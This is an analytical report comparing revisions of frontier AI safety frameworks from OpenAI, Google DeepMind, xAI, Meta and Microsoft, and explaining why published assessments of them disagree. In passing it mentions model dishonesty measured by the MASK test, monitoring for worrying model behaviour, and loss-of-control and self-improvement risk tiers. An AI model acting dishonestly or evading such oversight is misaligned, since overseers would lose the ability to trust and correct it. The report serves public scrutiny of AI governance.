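The beta defined "medium" for each kind of risk, so readers knew roughly how much danger OpenAI would accept in a released model. In biology, for example, a medium model could help existing experts make a known weapon, but could not give that ability to someone with basic training. Version 2 sets no comparable limit on the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI says it dropped "low" and "medium" because they were "not operationally involved" in its work. That is hard to reconcile with the beta's deployment rule, which depended on the word "medium".

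#### The thresholds

OpenAI also redrew its thresholds, making some easier to reach and others harder.

| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Biology, High | Includes a model that "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" | Covers only help for novices with known threats | Harder to reach |
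| Biology, Critical | Includes help that lets "anyone" create a known threat | Drops this route | Harder to reach |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research "fully autonomously", such as finding a twofold gain in computing efficiency | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months running | Harder to reach |
| Persuasion | Tracked at four levels | Not tracked | Removed |

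The cybersecurity change may have mattered in practice. OpenAI describes Astra as able to attack many well-protected systems, which closely follows the wording of one route to Critical in version 2. The beta's version of that route required a model to succeed across all software projects, a standard few systems could ever meet. Astra might have reached Critical under either version, because both have a second route for models that devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. Still, the lower threshold makes it more likely that OpenAI's strictest requirements apply early.

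The biology change, by contrast, loosens the requirements. Under the beta, a model that helped an expert create a new but weak biological threat counted as High, because OpenAI considered this "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats". In version 2, help with a novel threat counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, in which case the model is rated Critical. Help with a weak novel threat no longer triggers any safeguards unless the model meets another part of the definition. The change log doesn't mention this.

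OpenAI wrote that it stopped tracking persuasion risks because they don't fit its definition of severe harm and many of them need society-wide solutions. It now handles them through its usage policies and misuse investigations.

#### The halt at Critical

Version 2's pause clause is blunter than anything in the beta. For each of the three Tracked Categories, OpenAI's guideline at Critical is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The beta also restricted development at that level, but it exempted "safety-enhancing development" and let other work continue if OpenAI could "reasonably assure ourselves" that it was safe.

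The clause firmly requires a halt once a model reaches Critical, but only until OpenAI *specifies* the standards. Whether work may continue then depends on a separate requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Version 2 doesn't say whether or where OpenAI must publish the standards.

OpenAI wrote in the same document that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached Critical. "Expect" is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, so this was a forecast with some weight, not a duty. The September 2026 post that placed Astra at Critical still linked to the 2025 update and has its own section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The wording allows a lawyer to argue either that such a section satisfies the halt clause or that only a revised framework would.

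#### Rivals, derived models and outside access

The beta contains no competitor clause, but OpenAI added one in version 2 and announced it in the change log. OpenAI reasoned that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could raise the risk to the world and "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

OpenAI also takes rivals' models into account when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the adjustment clause's limits don't apply there. One of the four factors the group considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which includes other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. If a rival's release persuades the group that fewer safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has not "adjusted" any requirement, so it doesn't have to acknowledge an adjustment or show that its protections are still stronger than the rival's.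 OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which might reveal that a rival's release influenced the decision.

A footnote covers models that OpenAI makes from an existing one by distilling it (training a new model to imitate it), fine-tuning it (training it further) or quantizing it (storing it at lower precision). If the original did not cross the High threshold, the new model "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to run its tests as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective computing power more than doubled.

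Compressing a model rarely makes it more dangerous, so the footnote makes sense for distillation and quantization. But fine-tuning could bring out dangerous abilities that the base model didn't show, which is why OpenAI planned in the beta to fine-tune models for its tests. The exception for increased capabilities works only if OpenAI checks for them, and if "safety measures" includes testing, the footnote removes one occasion to check.

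OpenAI loosened its promises to outsiders more plainly:

- **Access.** OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its releases. It now promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Zhu first coded the old promise as removed, then as weakened.
- **Audits.** The beta said that independent third parties "will" audit the risk ratings, on a schedule set by the advisory group. In version 2, the group "may opt to get independent expert opinion". OpenAI still promises regular outside audits of its security controls.
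- **Drills.** OpenAI replaced safety drills, which the beta scheduled at least once a year, with continuous attempts to break its safeguards. It called this "a more durable approach".

The change log explains the end of the drills but mentions neither access nor audits.

Under the beta, the board of directors was also entitled to a monthly report on risks and to documents "without needing to proactively ask", and it had a say in appointments to the advisory group. Version 2 drops all three provisions. Instead, the board's safety committee has visibility into processes and can require reports. The change log's only item on governance is headed "Clarify the governance process".

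Some of the powers that Coggins and colleagues criticised in version 2 were already in the beta. The beta let OpenAI's leadership decide without the advisory group, using the same wording about a "filibuster", and let the board reverse a decision.

Version 2 also added a commitment that OpenAI "will" publish the scope of its testing, its results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for each major deployment, though it may redact them. The beta provided for sharing results inside the company and with the board but didn't promise to publish them.

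#### The rewrite of August 2026

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were nearing or crossing thresholds first outlined in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, as an intention to "evolve" the framework.

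The text needs a rewrite only partly because of its age, since OpenAI had already changed 32 of the beta's 41 commitments in April 2025. A more pressing reason is a gap that OpenAI itself pointed out in version 2, which gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models and a list of security controls but sets no equivalent standard for Critical.

Alongside the rewrite, OpenAI announced a new monitoring system that it said should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. Constantin reported that this monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of 18 November 2026, set out the company's safeguards by stage, from research to public release. Such posts describe OpenAI's current practices, which the company can drop without revising any standing commitment unless they are also in a framework.

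#### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code of Practice. It is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects and looser in others.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
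| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but the approach "remains exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked; related abilities under research | Three tiers, largely exploratory |
| Deployment | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk at High | No deployment while risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Development at Critical | Halt until OpenAI has specified standards | No equivalent |
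| Competitor clause | Yes | No |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "will" use third-party testers if it sees a need and they are available | "We may solicit and obtain input" |
| Revisions | Review at least once a year | Assessment at least every 12 months; change log with justifications within 30 days |

The lower scale of harm and the promise to justify changes benefit outsiders. However, OpenAI attaches no specific safeguards to any tier. The top cybersecurity tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt, so the document OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties lacks the company's strongest pause clause.

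### Google DeepMind

#### Version 2.0 to 3.0

In September 2025, Google DeepMind weakened, removed or relocated 17 of the 33 commitments in version 2.0. Its threshold for AI research shows how much a small edit can change. Zhu quotes both versions:

- **2.0:** the model "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates".
- **3.0:** the model "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

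Zhu coded this as a weakening because the new version dropped the number. That reason is questionable under Zhu's own rules, since an example introduced by "e.g." only illustrates a commitment. Two other edits are stronger evidence of a weakening. The old baseline was a fixed period, while "historical rates" could include recent years of unusually fast progress, which would make an acceleration harder to show. Google DeepMind, which told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions, also deleted "can". A model could cross the old threshold just by being able to speed up research, but it crosses the new one only after someone has used it to do so and progress has accelerated, which is late for safeguards meant to be in place beforehand.

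Three other changes made the text vaguer:

- "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming", meaning through simulated attacks, became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- Version 2.0 named three internal councils. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function".
- Google DeepMind used to list the sources it would draw on to monitor a model after release, but now simply mentions "post-market monitoring".

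The framework no longer names the councils, so an outsider who wants to check whether the right body approved a decision doesn't know which body to ask about. The company may have removed the names to avoid editing the framework whenever it reorganises.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also has a competitor clause, which version 2.0 lacked. It allows the risk a model adds beyond competitors' models to "inform" deployment decisions. "Inform" is weaker than OpenAI's "adjust", because Google DeepMind could consider rivals and still apply the same safeguards.

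The announcement was called "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". On Zhu's strict reading, it made none of the weakenings clear.

#### Version 3.0 to 3.1

In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened 10 of its framework's 39 commitments, weakened 6 and left 23 materially unchanged, and it added 11 new ones. The framework included a list of changes, which was the company's best account of its revisions so far. On the strict reading, the list made 8 of the 10 strengthenings clear but none of the 6 weakenings. It omitted three of the 27 material changes altogether, so it touched on at least three of the weakenings.

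Version 3.1 may not have restored what 3.0 took away. Zhu's comparison begins with version 3.0, so a strengthening could reverse an earlier loss or tighten something else. Even if all ten strengthenings had reversed losses from September, seven of those losses would remain.

### xAI

xAI changed the most in August 2025, when it weakened or dropped 17 commitments, and in June 2026, when it weakened or dropped 24.

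In its August 2025 revision, xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. Zhu coded the replacement as weaker on who does the testing. Two days later, xAI swapped the file under the same label. The only change was the removal of "AISI", an abbreviation used for government AI safety and security institutes, from a list of organisations xAI had worked with to identify topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged the edit immaterial because the sentence describes past work and contains no commitment, but it may still interest readers who had taken the list as evidence of government involvement.

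In December, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI made small changes to its framework and renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The timing and the new name, which resembles the law's term, suggest that xAI was preparing to comply.

In June 2026, xAI removed its clearest numerical limit, 50% dishonesty on the MASK test. The old passage also included a plan to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. xAI replaced the passage with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which apply to each risk it identifies and include "a margin of security".

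The old criterion was lax, because a model could be dishonest in almost half of the test cases and still pass. But anyone with access to the model could run the test and check the result. The new criterion covers more risks, but xAI alone decides what is acceptable. Zhu coded the change as a weakening, though someone who gave more weight to the wider scope could reasonably have called it mixed.

SB 53's duty to justify material changes was in force by then, but Zhu found no published account of the June revision. Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, which does not define "material modification."

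### Meta

Meta's April 2026 revision stood out for its 57 additions, but it also weakened some commitments. Most prominently, it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at the High risk threshold, a change Meta states openly in its change log.

The difference may be smaller than those two labels suggest. The old rule also called for Meta to add mitigations until the risk was moderate, at which point the ban presumably no longer applied. On that reading, both versions allow release once the risk has fallen, and the new one requires more proof, in the form of "strong additional evidence". On a stricter reading, the old ban depended on test results for the model itself, so safeguards added afterwards could not lift it. Zhu coded the change as a weakening with a "mixed" flag, which fits this uncertainty fairly well.

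Meta advertised its additions, but its change log has only seven items. Based on Zhu's counts, the log failed to make 42 of the 57 additions clear on the strict reading. A company can thus under-report even changes that reflect well on it by listing broad themes instead of individual commitments.

In March 2025, Meta replaced the file of version 1.1 without announcing it. The original framework covered models that "match or" exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so a model that only equalled the frontier fell outside the framework. Meta's duties then depended more on its rivals, because each stronger model a rival released raised the level a Meta model had to exceed before the framework applied. In the same file, Meta changed the trigger for its promise not to release a model from enabling "a catastrophic outcome" to enabling "a threat scenario".

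### Microsoft

Microsoft's February 2026 revision was modest, with 21 material changes. Its account of them was 291 words long, the shortest of the eight that Zhu measured, and on the strict reading it made only 3 of the changes clear. Microsoft halved how often it discusses improvements in order to match its regulatory obligations. The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have lowered its standard to the legal minimum. The law did not require this reduction, since a company that reviews its framework every six months also satisfies a twelve-month rule.

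## Why the assessments disagree

Four assessments of version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework seem hard to reconcile. Stelling and colleagues ranked it second among twelve frameworks. Coggins and colleagues concluded that it guarantees no risk mitigation. Zhu found that OpenAI had weakened, removed or relocated 30 of the 41 commitments in the beta version. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an expert panel gave the framework a C+, up from the D- that an earlier panel gave the beta in December 2024.

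All four results can hold, because each group compared the text with something different.

### What each group compared

OpenAI ranked second in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but with a score of only 33%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues marked each framework on 65 criteria, from 0% if the developer doesn't mention a practice to 100% if the text meets the highest standard. They gave discretionary wording fewer marks than firm wording. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and Stelling and colleagues call them an "aspirational benchmark". A framework that combined the best provision any developer had on each criterion would still score only 54%.

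Some of the marks and some of the affordance codes concern the same provisions.

| Provision in OpenAI's version 2 | Code from Coggins and colleagues | Score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports and recommends safeguards | Requests recommendations | 90% for an advisory committee |
| Leadership can decide without the group | Allows bypassing; refuses any blocking | 50% for challenging management, the joint highest score |
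| The board's committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them | Requests oversight and intervention | 90% for a board risk committee, the joint highest score |

Coggins and colleagues examined whether anyone at OpenAI could get around a safeguard, and found that the chief executive can. Stelling and colleagues examined whether OpenAI's framework describes the bodies that a well-run company would have, and found that it describes more of them than most frameworks do. They acknowledge that their criteria record whether a process is present, not whether it is well designed. The Future of Life Institute's panel seems to have taken both points into account. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group, but the framework still received a C+.

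Zhu compared version 2 of OpenAI's framework only with the beta, so OpenAI could drop most of its old promises and still rank above rivals that had promised less. For example, the beta included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk as they emerged. Stelling and colleagues treat its removal as a loss, but none of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on finding unknown risks, so dropping the workstream had little effect on OpenAI's rank.

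The panel's higher grade is harder to reconcile with Zhu's count, because both cover the change from the beta to version 2. The panel's members and grading sheet changed between the two grades, which may explain part of the rise. Reviewers may also have valued additions, such as OpenAI's promise to publish test results, more than the many small provisions it dropped. Scoring the beta on the same 65 criteria would help distinguish between these explanations. SaferAI's own 2024 ratings can't do this, because they also covered system cards and published research.

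The summer 2026 grades similarly differ from the same edition's finding on pause pledges because the grades measure where companies stand, while the finding concerns how their pledges have changed. Axios put the finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Zhu compared the same versions as Stelling and colleagues in two cases, Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to 3.0 and xAI's revision of August 2025. Both assessments found that the developers had loosened their commitments. Zhu calibrated the coding partly with examples from Stelling and colleagues, so the agreement is not fully independent. Stelling and colleagues also itemised only changes that lowered a score, while Zhu also counted changes that strengthened commitments.

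### Meta and Google DeepMind in reverse order

The assessments disagree more directly about Meta and Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but they report that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google DeepMind also ranked above Meta overall in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*.

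| Assessment | Meta | Google DeepMind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 21% | 20% | Framework text only |
| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 20% | Company practices as well as promises |
| Future of Life Institute, overall, summer 2025 | D (1.06) | C- (1.76) | Six domains |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, summer 2025 | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | Frameworks |
| Future of Life Institute, frameworks only, December 2025 | D+ (1.62) | C+ (2.45) | Frameworks |

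Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to reading only the frameworks, while others also counted evidence such as safety research and model cards. In their reading, Meta made more explicit commitments on modelling how harm might occur and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind used more discretionary wording.

This explains the summer 2025 index well. The panel gave the two frameworks the same score, and Google DeepMind's overall lead came from the other five domains.

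Differences in versions and headings do not explain why the Future of Life Institute's panel preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's by 0.83 points in December 2025. By then the panel had the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored, Meta's 1.1 and Google DeepMind's 3.0, and it used SaferAI's four headings. The most likely reason is that the two assessments treated the quality of thresholds differently. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) credits Meta with "the only outcome-based thresholds" but criticizes it for setting its trigger for mitigation too high. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect this problem, because a developer earns marks for defining a threshold even if a dangerous model would pass under it. Meta outscored Google DeepMind by 27% to 21% on the part of their assessment that covers thresholds.

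The panel may also have had more evidence about Google DeepMind than about Meta, because Google DeepMind answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire for that edition and Meta did not.

The gap behind the reversal is also very small. SaferAI gives equal weight to its four groups of criteria, and averaging the published group scores puts Meta about three quarters of a point ahead. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one from 25% to 50% would change a company's total by about 0.4 points, so two or three such changes could reverse the order. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score some passages differently, so it is safer to say they found the two frameworks about equally weak.

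The order may also have depended on timing. Google DeepMind's move to version 3.0 lowered its scores on four criteria, so it might have ranked ahead on version 2.0. The same revision also strengthened some of its commitments. Both companies have since replaced the texts that Stelling and colleagues scored. Zhu urges assessors to state which version they scored and to score the framework again after each revision.

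### Coding choices that shift the results

Some disagreements come from rules that a reader of the final percentages never sees.

One reason the assessments disagree is Zhu's rule that present-tense statements are as firm as statements with "will". Zhu adopted it after the first round of coding raised the question. Under this rule, a developer that rewrites "we will test" as "we test" has not changed how firm its commitment is.

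The rule also matters to the dispute about OpenAI. Anyone who reads the company's central deployment promise as a description of current practice will find version 2 much closer to the text Coggins and colleagues describe, which binds the company to very little.

Anthropic's security audits are harder to classify. Zhu first coded the old audit commitment as removed, then recoded it as relocated because Anthropic's compliance document states that its security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". If that sentence only describes current practice, the commitment has been removed. Zhu's weakening share is the same either way because it includes both removals and relocations.

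Whether additions offset removals makes a larger difference. If additions can cancel losses across the twelve version pairs, the frameworks grew slightly stronger overall, with 249 gains (76 strengthenings and 173 additions) and 230 losses. OpenAI's version 2 still has a negative balance, with 12 gains and 30 losses.

Scoring by criteria automatically lets additions offset deletions, because new text earns marks wherever a criterion covers it. Meta's many additions could therefore raise its score from SaferAI despite the commitments it weakened. This is reasonable if the new provision protects against the same danger as the old one, but much less reasonable if a developer replaces a commitment to halt with a commitment to report.

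Most of the assessors treat vaguer thresholds as a weakness. Google DeepMind's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons referred to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" in version 2.0, but to "uplift in reference scenarios" in version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's score for this and similar edits, and Zhu codes the loss of a numerical anchor as a weakening. The Future of Life Institute asks Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

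A general phrase can cover dangers that a specific one misses, and a precise number can be wrong. If the assessors are mistaken to favor specific commitments, they are all wrong in the same direction, so comparing their results will not reveal the error.

Zhu placed 69 material changes in the category for triggers and thresholds, which limits how much the assumption could matter to the result. Suppose Zhu counted all 69 as weakenings, which overstates the number. If none should have counted as a change, the weakening share would fall from 75% to 68%. If all 69 were really strengthenings, it would fall to 53%, still a narrow majority.

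The results also depend on the coder. On a sample of fifty rows, the two other Claude models that Zhu used as a check put the weakening share at 78% and 77%, compared with 85% under Zhu's own codes.

### Adaptation or weakening

These choices depend partly on whether looser wording is a loss at all. The Frontier Model Forum, which large US technology companies formed in 2023, has argued that it need not be. Stelling and colleagues report its argument that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Developers are also writing rules for capabilities that don't exist yet, so some of the early rules will turn out to be mistaken. A company that could never loosen a bad rule would have reason to promise very little.

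The argument about competitors supports only some of the revisions. It could justify the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. It does little to justify OpenAI's decision to drop the board's monthly risk report, or Google DeepMind's decision to stop naming the councils that review its safety decisions, because keeping those provisions would have done little to slow either company in a race.

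Standards that depend on rivals also risk the industry-wide loosening that Stelling and colleagues warn of. Meta's first framework, for example, set its threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. Under a rule like that, once one developer releases a dangerous model, the next developer's model is less likely to meet the threshold.

Stelling and colleagues don't claim that every loosening is bad. A developer might simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. Outsiders can't know this unless the developer gives its reasons, and the ambiguity may matter most when a change happens around the time of an important release.

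How serious it is for a company to revise or loosen its framework depends on what the framework is for. If it mainly helps the company learn to manage risk, frequent revision is a sign that it is working. If regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to it, an unexplained loosening is a loss even when the company had a good reason. Stelling and colleagues leave open which purpose should prevail, but they find that current frameworks are better suited to learning. California's SB 53, however, is based on holding companies to their frameworks.

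Explaining a revision may not be enough to show readers everything that changed. Stelling and colleagues cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as evidence that a company can explain a revision publicly. But Anthropic's explanation, which ran to more than 14,000 words, omitted many of the smaller changes that Zhu found.

Across the eight pairs for which Zhu had an account, longer accounts tended to be only slightly more complete (a rank correlation of -0.24 between length and the share of changes left unannounced). The correlation was stronger for the number of separate items in an account (-0.58), though eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Zhu therefore wants the law to require a list of every material change and its direction. Such a list would show outsiders what to ask about, but they would still need the developer's reasons to judge the answer.

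Zhu also considers why developers say less about loosened commitments than about strengthened ones. If the people who write change logs miss changes made by other departments, they should omit both kinds equally often. If organisations prefer to publicise what looks good, they should omit loosened commitments more often, as they did on the strict reading. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the change log writers may just be proud of the new provisions. On the lenient reading the difference almost disappears, so the pattern is weak evidence against the developers' good faith.

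Stelling and colleagues accept that independent audits can hold a company accountable even where its public promises are loose, and some of their criteria reward such audits. Few developers offer them, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for internal audit. On external audit, G42 scored highest with 90%, for promising a yearly check on whether it complies with its framework, which SaferAI helped write. Anthropic scored 75% for its procedural reviews.

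Developers hold much of the evidence that would settle such questions, and some assessors let them supply it. Zhu promises to correct any code that a developer shows to be wrong. The Future of Life Institute gives developers a questionnaire. Meta answered it for the summer 2026 edition but not for the previous one, while xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026.
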